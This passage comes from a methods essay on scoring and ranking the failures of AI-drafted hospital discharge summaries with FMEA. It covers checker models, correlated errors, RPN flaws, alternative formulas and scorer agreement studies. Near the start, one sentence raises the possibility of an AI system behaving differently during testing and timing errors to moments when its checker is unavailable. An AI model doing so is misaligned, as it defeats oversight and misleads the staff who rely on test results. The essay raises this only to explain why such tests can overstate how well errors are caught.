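Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. They had more success when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both would still score 4 on the hospital's scale, no better than the physicians' score for A.

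Even a good checker adds little if it fails on the same cases as the model it checks. Suppose physicians miss 60% of omissions and a second model misses 50%. If their misses are unrelated, 30% of omissions get past both, but this rises to 50% if the physicians also miss every omission the second model misses. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so one cannot simply multiply their reliabilities.

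In the discharge example, the model may omit a medicine because only a scanned letter mentions it and the software can't read the scan. A checking model that works from the same scan will miss the omission, and so will a physician who relies on the extracted text. The dispensing pharmacy's list would be a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the scan.

Planted errors can hide this weakness. When staff delete a line from a correct draft, the medicine is still legible in the record, so a checking model has a fair chance of finding it. The drafting model's own omissions may mostly involve medicines that are hard to find in the record. To test a checking model, staff should therefore include real omissions from the audit, or plant errors only where the record is as hard to read as it was in those cases.

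The tests that set a checker's thresholds can have the same problem. Bedi and colleagues adjusted their aid so that the share of documents containing an unsupported sentence it hadn't flagged should be no more than 15%. When they altered the answers used for this adjustment to contain the same mistakes as the checking model, that share rose to 27% on a set of discharge summaries. In normal use, the answers came from GPT-5 and the checks from the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the researchers acknowledge that the two models may make related errors.

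Test results will also overstate detection if a system behaves differently during testing. Gan and Gan raise the related possibility of errors timed to moments when the usual checker is unavailable.

### Whether detectability belongs in the ranking

Many definitions of risk do not include a separate detectability score. VDA itself defines risk as the combination of an undesirable event's probability and its consequences. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI agents, ranks failures by severity, probability and exposure. If the undesirable event is harm to a patient, its probability already includes the chance that nobody notices the error in time, so scoring detectability as well would count that chance twice.

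Critics can also object that an optimistic D score can lower the ranking of a severe failure. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* describes a radiotherapy machine whose radioactive source sticks in the exposed position while the emergency shutter fails. Its RPN is modest even with worst-case severity, because the double failure is very unlikely and staff would notice it quickly. The analysts defend this result, and their emergency drills give it some support, but a team with no drills could assign the same low D and get the same RPN. The scanned-beam analysis guards against this by treating any failure with a severity above 5 out of 10 as high risk, whatever its RPN.

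The case for keeping D is that analysts usually don't know the probability of harm. In the discharge example, O covers errors in unreviewed drafts, so ranking the failures by O and S alone would ignore that physicians catch nine out of ten wrong doses but only four out of ten omitted medicines. A team that left out D would have to account for these catch rates when estimating the probability of harm, and might not write down its assumption.

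D therefore belongs in the ranking if the hospital counted errors in drafts, but not if it counted them in signed summaries. Even a hospital that counts errors in signed summaries has good reason to run the planted-error test. A rise in those errors could mean that the model has got worse or that physicians have stopped reading the drafts, and these problems need different remedies.

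## Combining the three scores into a priority

The hospital in the invented example now has three scores for each failure mode and too little money to deal with every mode at once. Most teams would multiply the scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). The table also shows the escape rate, the share of all cases in which a failure happens and goes unnoticed. The analysts calculate it by multiplying the share of drafts with the error by the share of those errors that physicians miss.

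| Failure mode | O | S | D | RPN | Escapes per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a current medicine is omitted | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 3% × 60% = 180 |
| B: a dose is wrong | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 | 0.2% × 10% = 2 |
| C: the follow-up date is wrong | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 8% × 30% = 240 |

By RPN, A comes first and B ties with C. Physicians miss 120 wrong dates for every wrong dose, or about 480 wrong dates and four wrong doses a year if the hospital discharges 20,000 patients annually. Most of the wrong dates lead only to a telephone call, but any of the wrong doses might kill a patient. Ranking B and C equally therefore treats one wrong dose as being as serious as 120 wrong dates. Nobody at the hospital chose that figure, though a clinician might defend it, or one ten times higher.

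B and C tie because each has the scores 2, 3 and 5, in different columns. Any formula that treats the three columns alike will also tie them.

The audit and planted-error results come from samples, and some of their intervals span more than one score. B could score 2 or 3 for occurrence and 1 to 3 for detectability, so its RPN could be from 10 to 45. C's could be 20 or 30, and A's 48 or 64. A therefore stays first, but the order of B and C is uncertain. A's lead also depends on the severity scores. At a hospital where nobody followed up missed appointments, C would score 4 for severity, and its RPN of 40 to 60 would overlap with A's.

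Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives roughly 90 to 320 escapes per 10,000 drafts for A, from under 1 to 16 for B, and 115 to 450 for C. These ranges are generous because both estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. They show that B escapes far less often than A or C, but not whether A escapes less often than C.

### Objections to multiplying

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* points out that multiplying ordinal scores gives no meaningful result. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) explains that multiplication requires a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. The Fahrenheit scale has equal steps, but its zero is arbitrary, so 80 degrees is not a third hotter than 60. Occurrence, severity and detectability scores have neither equal steps nor a true zero, and Wheeler calls their product "nonsense squared".

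The priority ranking can depend on the numbers used to label the levels. If only the order of the levels matters, a team could label its five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5 without changing their meaning. Suppose the three scores are multiplied, and one failure is at the middle level on all three scales while another is at the top level on two and the bottom level on the third. With labels 1 to 5, the first failure ranks higher, at 27 to 25. With the other labels, the second ranks higher, at 256 to 64.

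| Labels | Middle, middle, middle | Top, top, bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 16 × 16 × 1 = 256 |

The order reverses although nobody has changed their mind about either failure.

Bowles raises the same objection in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), along with three others: the scale has gaps, very different failures can have the same RPN, and a small change in one score can have a large or small effect on the RPN. Three ten-point scales give 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, and three five-point scales give 125 combinations but only 30. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi note in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (2019) that no RPN falls between 900 and 1,000, while 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. One more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if O and D are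 both 8, but only 1 if both are 1.

Wheeler examines the 15 combinations of scores that give an RPN of 360, which is higher than the RPNs of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations. Under the car industry's criteria, one of the 15 is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it during design. Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch during design.

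*A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) adds that multiplying assumes the three scores are equally important and that the same number means the same degree of danger on every scale. At the hospital, an occurrence score of 4 means that 1% to 5% of drafts contain the error, and a severity score of 4 means lasting harm. It is hard to say what would make those two equally dangerous, yet swapping a failure's occurrence and severity scores doesn't change its RPN.

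### Arguments for keeping the RPN

A modest defence of the RPN is that it only starts a discussion. The team sorts the rows, looks at the top of the list, and argues about anything that seems out of place. The tie between B and C then does little harm, because someone will notice that only one of them can kill. The Automotive Industry Action Group, which publishes the American car industry's manual, took a similar view when it suggested that teams not use the RPN as their primary means of assessing risk (AIAG, 2008).

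This defence fails when a team applies a cut-off. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* reports that, by convention, a team must take corrective action when an RPN exceeds 125. Under this rule, a moderate failure with scores of S = 5, O = 5 and D = 6 requires action because its RPN is 150, but a catastrophic failure with scores of S = 10, O = 4 and D = 3 does not, because its RPN is 120.

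There is also a mathematical argument for combining the scores, though by adding them instead of multiplying them. If each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the score is a logarithm of that quantity. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the quantities, so the sum would rise and fall with the risk. Ciani and colleagues report that the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes such a sum as an alternative for logarithmic scales.

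The occurrence scale used in radiotherapy is close to logarithmic, as the percentages given by Emert and colleagues show.

| Score | Frequency of the failure | Share that goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | under 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | under 1% | 10% |
| 8 | under 2% | 15% |
| 9 | under 5% | 20% |
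| 10 | over 5% | over 20% |

Each step up the occurrence scale roughly doubles the failure frequency. The detectability scale is less regular. Going from 1 to 2 multiplies the share of undetected failures by twenty, while going from 8 to 9 increases it by only a third.

With these figures, the RPN misrepresents how much a change reduces the failure rate. Lowering O from 10 to 5 and lowering it from 2 to 1 both halve the RPN, but the first makes the failure at least 25 times rarer and the second only twice as rare. Multiplying the scores can also rank failures in the wrong order. A failure with O = 5 and D = 5 escapes detection in at most 4 cases per 100,000, and one with O = 9 and D = 2 in up to 10 per 100,000. Multiplying O by D gives 25 and 18, which ranks the less frequent escape first. Adding them gives 10 and 11, which is the right order.

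Emert and colleagues call the two scales "highly non-linear" and mention an exponential formula, but keep the product for consistency and convenience. They defend it only for comparing checks on the same workflow under the same scoring rules, and for conclusions about overall patterns. Across 44 failure modes in proton therapy, checks based on the machine's log files lowered the total RPN by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7% and an independent dose calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues warn readers not to take these percentages as reductions in risk. Even the comparison between checks depends on the numbers assigned to the scale levels. A check that lowers D from 10 to 5 halves the RPN, although on their scale it reduces undetected failures at least tenfold. The narrow lead of log files over measurements might therefore disappear with different numbers.

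### Rankings that survive any formula

Multiplying the scores keeps two failures in the right order if one scores at least as high as the other on all three scales. The medical-imaging FMEA by Mercolli and colleagues includes three causes of a wrong AI prediction that meet this condition.

| Cause | O | S | D | RPN | Reasons for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | With no details of the model, the user has to assume it is unreliable; it could miss a tumour without anyone noticing |
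| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 | The system seldom receives the wrong kind of data, and the output would usually look wrong |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Rare and almost impossible to overlook, but it could seriously delay treatment |

No score rises from one row of the table to the next, so any sensible rule will rank the three causes in this order. But the ratios between the RPNs mean much less. A non-robust model has 8 times the RPN of improper input and 48 times that of a hardware failure. Emert and colleagues use a scale from the same source, and by their percentages a wrong prediction would go undetected in at least 1 case in 10,000 for a non-robust model, 1 in a million for improper input and 1 in 100 million for a hardware failure. Mercolli and colleagues instead define a D of 10 as a failure that people detect at most 20% of the time, which would raise the figure for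 a non-robust model at least fourfold.

The scores are expert guesses, so none of these rates is a measurement. Mercolli and colleagues admit that the RPN is uncertain and ask whether multiplying the scores is meaningful.

Another row in their analysis, a doctor's own error in interpreting the data, scores O = 3, S = 10 and D = 4, for an RPN of 120. It is more severe than the wrong prediction from a non-robust model but easier to detect, so its rank depends on how much weight the team gives to severity. The ranking of A, B and C at the hospital also depends on that weight, because A is more severe than C but less frequent, and B is more severe than either but rarer and easier to detect.

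### Other formulas

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the product, and the table applies four of them to the discharge summaries. Ciani and colleagues discuss the first three. Wheeler proposed the fourth, a severity-first code made by writing the scores side by side in the order S, O, D.

| Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: S + O + D | 12 | 10 | 10 | A, then B and C tied |
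| Sum of powers: 3^S + 3^O + 3^D | 243 | 279 | 279 | B and C tied, then A |
| Severity as a power: O × D × e^S | 874 | 890 | 111 | B, A, C |
| Severity-first code | 444 | 532 | 253 | B, A, C |

The highest score dominates the sum of powers. Wrong appointment dates are very common, so this method ranks them above a missing heart medicine. Using severity as a power separates B from C, but it ranks B only narrowly above A, and that lead would disappear if B's occurrence score fell to 2.

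Ciani and colleagues compared the RPN with alternative formulas on ten failure modes of an air-conditioning system for trains. Every formula ranked the same electrical failure first, and the researchers judged the RPN's order the most reasonable overall. They did not check that judgement against later failures, but it suggests that a more elaborate formula may not help.

A team can also give the scores different weights. If the hospital adds the scores but counts severity twice, A gets 16, B gets 15 and C gets 12. If it counts severity three times, A and B tie at 20, and any higher weight puts B first. Because the weight can change the ranking, the team needs a reason for its choice that doesn't depend on the ranking it produces.

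Franceschini and Galetto combine the scores without arithmetic. Their method gives each of the three scales an importance level, then reverses it, so that on a five-level scale 5 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 5. For each failure, the analyst compares each score with the reversed importance of its scale and keeps the higher of the two. The lowest of the three results is the failure's priority, so a low score on an unimportant scale can't pull the priority down.

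Suppose the hospital gives severity an importance of 5, occurrence 3 and detectability 1. The reversed levels are 1, 3 and 5. The analyst compares B's scores of 5, 3 and 2 with these levels, keeps the higher number in each pair (5, 3 and 5), and takes the lowest of those, 3. A gets 4 and C gets 2, so the order is A, B, C. If all three scales have an importance of 5, B and C tie again at 2.

In Franceschini and Galetto's example, a car's cooling fan, the choice of importance levels can move the failure with the lowest of the four RPNs (42) to first place. The method uses only the order of the levels, but it still assumes that a given level means the same danger on each scale. With equal importance, a single low score also determines the priority, so a common and lethal failure that staff nearly always catch would get the lowest possible priority.

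Fuzzy methods allow a score to belong partly to two levels. For example, an analyst might treat the 10% of wrong doses that physicians miss as mostly "low" and partly "moderate". The method then applies rules such as "if severity is very high, occurrence is moderate and few errors go undetected, the priority is high", and combines the results. This handles scores near a boundary sensibly, but five levels on three scales can require 125 rules. Ciani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask an expert for hundreds of such judgements, and point out that the rules reintroduce the subjectivity the method was meant to reduce. B's priority would depend mainly on the rule for lethal errors that physicians usually catch, which the hospital's clinicians could debate without fuzzy mathematics.

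### The criticality matrix

A criticality matrix plots severity against probability, so it requires no multiplication. It has no axis for detectability, but a team can include detection by using the escape rate as the probability. The hospital's matrix below uses the occurrence bands from its audit.

| Severity | Under 0.01% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.1–1% | 1–5% | Over 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: death | | B | | | |
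| 4: lasting harm | | | | A | |
| 3: temporary harm | | | | | |
| 2: inconvenience | | | | C | |
| 1: no effect | | | | | |

A and C are in the same column and A is more severe, so A comes before C. The grid alone doesn't determine where B belongs. Teams usually colour the cells to show which failures need action, so the hospital would have to decide openly whether a lethal error that escapes twice in 10,000 drafts needs action.

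The analyst Cox has shown that these matrices can also rank risks wrongly. Suppose a matrix has a frequency band of 1% to 5% and a boundary between two severity levels at £1,000. One failure happens in 1.1% of cases and costs £1,100, or about £12 per case. Another happens in 4.9% of cases and costs £900, or about £44 per case. Both fall in the same frequency band, but the first is one severity level higher, so the matrix ranks it above the second, which costs more than three times as much on average. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of an earlier version of the American military safety standard reversing the order of two environmental hazards in this way.

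Such reversals are more likely when the rarer failures are also the more severe ones. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than a random ranking, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains. It is common for rarer failures to be more severe, and the hospital's errors follow this pattern. Wrong dates are the most frequent and the mildest, while wrong doses are the rarest and the worst. The matrix is fairly safe for comparing A with C, which have similar escape rates and very different severities, but much less so for ranking B against either.

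### Putting severity first

Many teams treat severity as a special case. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of the handling of trial medicines, used five-point scales and selected every failure with a severity of 5, as well as those with the highest criticality scores. Under this rule, the hospital would have to deal with B regardless of its RPN.

Wheeler's severity-first code goes further, because it uses occurrence and detectability only to break ties within a severity level. It gives each of the 125 combinations its own rank without multiplication. But it ranks 511 above 455, and few clinicians would deal with them in that order. On the hospital's scales, 511 is a potentially lethal error that escapes in fewer than 1 draft in 200,000, while 455 is an error that could cause lasting harm and escapes in more than 1 in 25.

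AIAG and the German car industry association VDA introduced the action priority table in 2019, and SAE International (2021) later included it in its own FMEA standard. The analyst looks up the combination of severity, occurrence and detection scores to find a priority of High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection. For a High priority, the team must either improve the controls or record why the existing ones are adequate. It should do the same for Medium and may do so for Low.

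Quality Digest (2020) illustrates the difference with two failures that both have an RPN of 240. One has S = 10, O = 8 and D = 3, and can kill a customer. The other has S = 3, O = 8 and D = 10, and is at worst a minor annoyance. The table rates the first High and the second Medium. In *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022), High ratings occur at RPNs as low as 54, and Low ratings at RPNs as high as 210.

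The table groups the ten-point scores into five bands for severity, five for occurrence and four for detection. A reader can match the hospital's levels to these bands by rank, but only approximately, because the car industry's definitions differ from the hospital's.

| | S | O | D | Action priority | Other ratings the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7–8 | 6–7 | 7–10 | High | None |
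| B | 9–10 | 4–5 | 2–4 | High | Medium, Low |
| C | 2–3 | 8–10 | 5–6 | Medium | Low |

B's rating is the least certain. If wrong doses are slightly rarer than the audit suggests, B falls from High straight to Low. The table also rates any failure with an occurrence score of 1 as Low, even if it is lethal and undetectable. A team could therefore dismiss an AI system's worst failure by giving it an occurrence score of 1 without the thousands of failure-free cases needed to support that score.

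In the medical-imaging FMEA, the table rates the non-robust model Medium and the other two causes Low. It also gives different priorities to two rows with the same RPN of 120. A doctor's own error in reading the data (O = 3, S = 10, D = 4) is Low, while a doctor's misreading caused by faulty AI output (O = 6, S = 10, D = 2) is High.

*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compares the table with the usual radiotherapy rule, which selects failure modes with an RPN in the top quarter or a severity of 8 or more. Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored 63 failure modes, and the researchers combined the scores in three ways.

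| Scores used | Selected by action priority (High or Medium) | Selected by the usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all physicists | 8 | 24 |
| Highest score on each scale | 38 | 30 |
| Lowest O, highest S, average D | 7 | 30 |

Rangel and colleagues prefer the action priority table, partly because it gave them a shorter list and seemed less affected by differences between scorers. Their results give some reason for doubt, since the table selected from 7 to 38 failures, while the usual rule selected from 24 to 30. The usual rule is steady partly because the top quarter of RPNs always contributes 15 or 16 failures, whatever the scores. In the comparison they relied on, which used the lowest occurrence scores, the table also left out a failure with a severity of 9, a collision between the machine and a patient. A shorter list is an advantage only if the low occurrence and detectability scores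 that shortened it are correct.

### Escape rates by severity class

A team that has measured its error and miss rates can report how many failures escape in each severity class, instead of converting the rates into scores and combining them. The hospital would also need to split A, because its 180 escapes include both dangerous and harmless omissions. The table assumes, as in the section on severity, that three of the 30 omissions in the audit involved anticoagulants and the rest involved low-risk medicines.

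| Worst credible effect | Failure mode | Escapes per 10,000 drafts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | B: a dose is wrong | 2 | under 1 to 16 |
| Lasting harm | A1: an anticoagulant is omitted | 18 | 3 to 64 |
| Inconvenience | C: the follow-up date is wrong | 240 | 115 to 450 |
| No effect | A2: a low-risk medicine is omitted | Not measured, at most about 270 | |

A2 has no estimate because staff planted only dangerous omissions when they tested the physicians. The upper limit assumes that physicians miss every low-risk omission.

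Unlike RPNs, these figures have a plain meaning. Halving the number of escapes halves the number of patients who receive a wrong summary. A team can also add up the escapes within a class, whereas the sum of two RPNs is meaningless. If wrong allergy warnings could also kill and escaped 3 times in 10,000 drafts, the total for that class would be 5, or slightly less if some drafts contained both errors.

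The figures are for errors that reach patients, not for injuries. Many dosing errors are too small to matter, and a pharmacist may stop others. To estimate deaths, the hospital would also need the probability that an undetected error kills someone.

Escape rates don't produce a single ranking either, because the hospital still has to decide how many wrong dates are as bad as one wrong dose. At the measured rates, B deserves priority over C if that number is more than 120. At the extremes of the two ranges, the threshold could be as low as 7 or as high as about 7,000. If the clinicians choose 50, they need more data on wrong doses before they can rank the two. If they choose 100,000, B comes first even after allowing for the audit's sampling error.

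Escape rates are the best basis for the ranking when a team has counted both errors and misses. For a new system, or for an attack whose frequency nobody can estimate, the action priority table is a better fallback than the RPN because it doesn't let a low detectability score cancel out a high severity score so easily. Whichever method it uses, the team should show the three scores beside the result so that readers can distinguish frequent minor failures from rare fatal ones.

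## Checking whether the scores are repeatable and correct

Every ranking in the last section relies on the three scores being repeatable and correct. A second team might have scored the same failures differently, in which case the ranking depends on who did the scoring. Two teams might also agree and both be wrong. For example, two Goddard engineers who scored from the mistaken legend in Lindsey's worksheet would agree on every row and rank the best-guarded failures highest.

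Agreement between scorers is easier to check than correctness, because it only requires several people to score the same cases independently. To check whether a score is correct, a team needs records of what happened in use, and few teams have good ones.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent assessors give the same answer to the same case, corrected for chance. The correction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a second auditor reviews the hospital's 1,000 drafts. Like the first, she finds 30 with an omitted medicine and two with a wrong dose, but some of the drafts she flags are different from the ones the first auditor flagged.

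| | Omitted medicine | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that each auditor marked | 30 | 2 |
| Drafts that both marked | 20 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Auditors who each marked 30 drafts at random would still agree on about 94% of them, because neither would have marked most of the drafts. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction:

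κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For omitted medicines, κ is (0.98 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently, and for rare failures its estimate is very low. The auditors' agreement therefore looks almost perfect by AC1 but middling by the other statistic. It is simpler and more informative here to take the drafts that at least one auditor marked and count how many both marked. For omissions this was 20 of 40, and for wrong doses it was one in three. These disagreements can also affect the occurrence score. The omission rate is 2% if the hospital counts only the drafts both auditors marked and 4% if it counts every marked draft, and both rates score 4. For wrong doses the rates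 are 0.1% and 0.3%, and 0.1% is the boundary between scores of 2 and 3.

For severity and detectability scores, a weighted kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. The intraclass correlation is an alternative that compares the variation between cases with the variation between assessors. It can measure the reliability of a single assessor's scores or of the average of several assessors' scores. If it is 0.3 for a single assessor, which is poor, it is 8 × 0.3 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or 0.77, for the average of eight. A hospital that will rely on one physician's scores needs the single-assessor figure.

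Researchers often describe agreement between raters with a word instead of a number. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". "Good" usually means 0.61 to 0.80 for a kappa but 0.75 to 0.90 for an intraclass correlation.

### The Geneva study

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers could apply FMECA consistently to summaries much like those in the discharge example. A panel of eight experts from different disciplines reviewed the literature and brainstormed to produce a final list of 14 failure modes, grouped into categories. They also adapted occurrence, severity and detectability into five-point ordinal scales.

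The researchers then had GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model, write 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers independently marked the failures in the summaries over two rounds. Their agreement improved in the second round, when it was moderate to substantial for identifying failure modes and good for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers were confident in their evaluations and gave the method a mean score of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on ease of use.

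Bednarczyk and colleagues conclude that the method is reproducible, but their abstract describes the agreement only in words, without naming the statistic or giving the wording of the scales. The choice of statistic can make a large difference, as the two auditors' results show. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, for instance, reviewers at a Dutch hospital reached 0.866 on Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scores. That figure can't be compared with a kappa from another hospital. It also measures agreement on an overall score, and two reviewers can both rate a summary 4 out of 5 while objecting to different sentences.

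The severity and detectability results depend on which failures the reviewers identify. Two reviewers can compare their severity scores only for errors they both noticed, unless they count an unmarked error as zero. They can therefore agree well on severity even when quite a few errors were noticed by only one of them.

Bednarczyk and colleagues did not report agreement on occurrence, perhaps because a team can calculate occurrence from the marked errors instead of asking reviewers for an opinion. But 36 summaries are far too few for that calculation. By the formula in the section on occurrence, 36 independent summaries without a particular failure would show only that its rate is below about 8%. On the discharge team's scale, a failure that nobody had seen could still score 5. The summaries were also not independent, because there were nine per patient on average. If summaries for the same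 patient tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to four cases than to 36, and four cases without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 53%.

With only four patients, the improvement between rounds is also harder to interpret. Clearer definitions may have helped, or the reviewers may have come to know the patients' histories. A test on new patients, scored by people who had no part in writing the list, would help distinguish these explanations.

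The study gives reasonable support for the narrower claim that reviewers who share a list of failures and have practised with it can largely agree on which ones a summary contains and how serious they are. This finding is useful to a hospital whose auditors currently work without a list. Their agreement doesn't show whether another team would have drawn up the same list.

### When two teams start from nothing

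In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber tested whether the scores are repeatable by asking two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust to each analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises how the two teams' analyses differed.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-processes | 23 | 29 | |
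| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total RPN | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams did not agree on the five most important failures. Both listed about 50 failures, so the fourfold gap in total RPN comes mostly from how they scored. Comparing the hospitals by these totals would have made one look far more dangerous. Some of the differences may be real, because hospitals can have different equipment and habits, but this is unlikely to explain why two thirds of each list was missing from the other.

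The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Each team listed 50 failures, and 17 appear on both lists. If each list were a random draw from the same pool of failures, the pool would contain about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147. The teams found 83 between them, so both would have missed about 64. The true number is probably higher, since both teams will have thought of the obvious failures.

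Individuals differ in the same way. The six physicists in the study by Faught and colleagues together listed 22 ways a language model might fail as a policy adviser, and 11 of these were each listed by only one physicist.

These results don't contradict the Geneva study, in which the reviewers worked from a finished list. A shared list removes the largest source of disagreement, but a failure missing from the list will be missing from every worksheet, and agreement between the reviewers won't reveal the omission.

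### Comparing the scores with records

*Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* compared FMEA scores with incident records for a form of radiotherapy. Hospitals had already used FMEA for years, but the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to make this comparison.

Kim, Juneja and Viscariello describe a method for estimating occurrence and detectability in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*. Their radiotherapy clinic checks each treatment plan before treatment starts and again in the first week. If both checks are equally good, the errors found by the second show how many the first must have missed. Let N₀ be the number of errors, c the chance that a check catches one, and N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the first and second checks catch. Then

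N₁ = N₀ × c

N₂ = (N₀ − N₁) × c

and solving for the two unknowns gives

c = 1 − N₂ / N₁

N₀ = N₁² / (N₁ − N₂)

In 2,358 chart checks, the clinic caught eight dose-calculation errors on the first check and two on the second. These counts give a catch rate c of 75% per check and a total N₀ of about 11 errors, so one error probably got past both checks. The error occurred in about 0.5% of plans, and about 6% of errors (0.25 × 0.25) would escape both checks. A published expert consensus had implied an occurrence rate of 0.15% and an escape rate of 2%.

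Both estimates are about three times the experts' figures, but Kim and colleagues reject only the experts' occurrence figure, 0.15%, for their clinic. At that rate, they would have expected to catch about three errors in the first check, but they caught eight. If 2% of errors escaped both checks, as the experts estimated, they would have expected to catch about 8.5 errors in the first check and 1.1 in the second. Ten errors are too few to distinguish that from the eight and two they caught. A clinic can therefore test an occurrence score with much less data than a detectability score.

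The gap was far larger for the inaccurate contours mentioned in the section on detectability. The experts' consensus was about 5 for detectability and 6 for occurrence, but the clinic's records gave 10 for both. On the radiotherapy scales in the last section, a score of 10 means a rate at least ten times higher than the experts' scores do.

Much of the gap arises because the clinic defined the failure more broadly, logging trivial slips that the experts' scores did not cover. Trivial slips are more common, which raises occurrence, and staff have less reason to look for them, so a larger share goes undetected. The clinic did not count harmful contours separately, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain for them alone.

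Kim and colleagues point out that the RPNs are nevertheless about the same. With a severity of 2 for the trivial slips, the clinic's RPN is 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, and the experts' is 5 × 6 × 6.2 = 186. This match is poor evidence that the experts were right, because the two RPNs describe different failures. The logged slips also had severities of 1 to 3, so choosing 1 or 3 instead of 2 would have made the clinic's RPN 100 or 300. The researchers propose a better remedy, which is to decide before counting begins how severe an error must be, and to log only errors at that level.

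The method also assumes that the two checks are equally good and fail independently. Suppose the discharge hospital adds a pharmacist's check after the physician's. Of 30 omitted medicines, the physicians catch 12 and miss 18. A pharmacist who is just as good and fails independently catches seven of the 18. The formulas then give 29 omissions and a miss rate of 58%, close to the truth. But if most of the 18 appear only in a scanned letter that neither the physicians nor the pharmacist can read, the pharmacist might catch three. The formulas then give 16 omissions and a miss rate of 25%, and the physicians' detectability score improves from 4 to 3 because the pharmacist caught fewer omissions.

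The same doubt applies when a second check finds no errors. Kim and colleagues mention a clinic where this happened, which implies a detectability score of 1 for the first check. Elsewhere, reviewers caught only 38% of the errors that reached them, which corresponds to a score of 10. The first clinic may have had excellent staff, or its second check may have rarely caught errors.

### What incident reports can test

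Most hospitals have no such double check, but they do collect incident reports. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared their two teams' worksheets with three years of reports from the same trust. The teams had listed the failures described in 13 of the 22 reports that fitted the scope of the analysis. Of the other nine reports, two concerned giving the drug by the wrong route and seven concerned omitted doses. Neither team had thought of omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, though the guide word "missing" might have prompted someone to do so.

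The scores didn't match the reports well either. The teams mostly gave severities between 5 and 7 out of 10, but staff had classed every matching incident as causing minor harm or none. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while staff mostly expected about one recurrence a year. Shebl and colleagues found no significant correlation for either score, though they report coefficients of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. A coefficient as high as 0.77 would normally be significant with eight or more pairs, so the comparison may have been too small to show whether the scores agreed with the reports.

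These mismatches are weaker evidence against the scores than they appear. An incident report records what happened to one patient, while an FMEA severity score usually rates the worst credible outcome, so the FMEA score should be higher. Reports also capture few errors. One comparison cited in the study found that reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events found by a systematic review of patients' records. At that rate, 22 reports in three years would represent roughly 370 events, or ten a month.

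However, under-reporting can't explain the omitted doses, because seven reports are enough to prove that a failure exists. Incident reports are therefore a good way to check whether a list is complete, but under-reporting makes them a poor test of whether its occurrence scores are too high.

Published evaluations can also leave out failures. The Dutch hospital study excluded six of 300 discharges because the software failed to generate a summary. That is sensible in a study of summary quality, but a team scoring occurrence should include those cases, since a missing summary is a failure mode and a rate of 2% would score 4 on the discharge team's scale.

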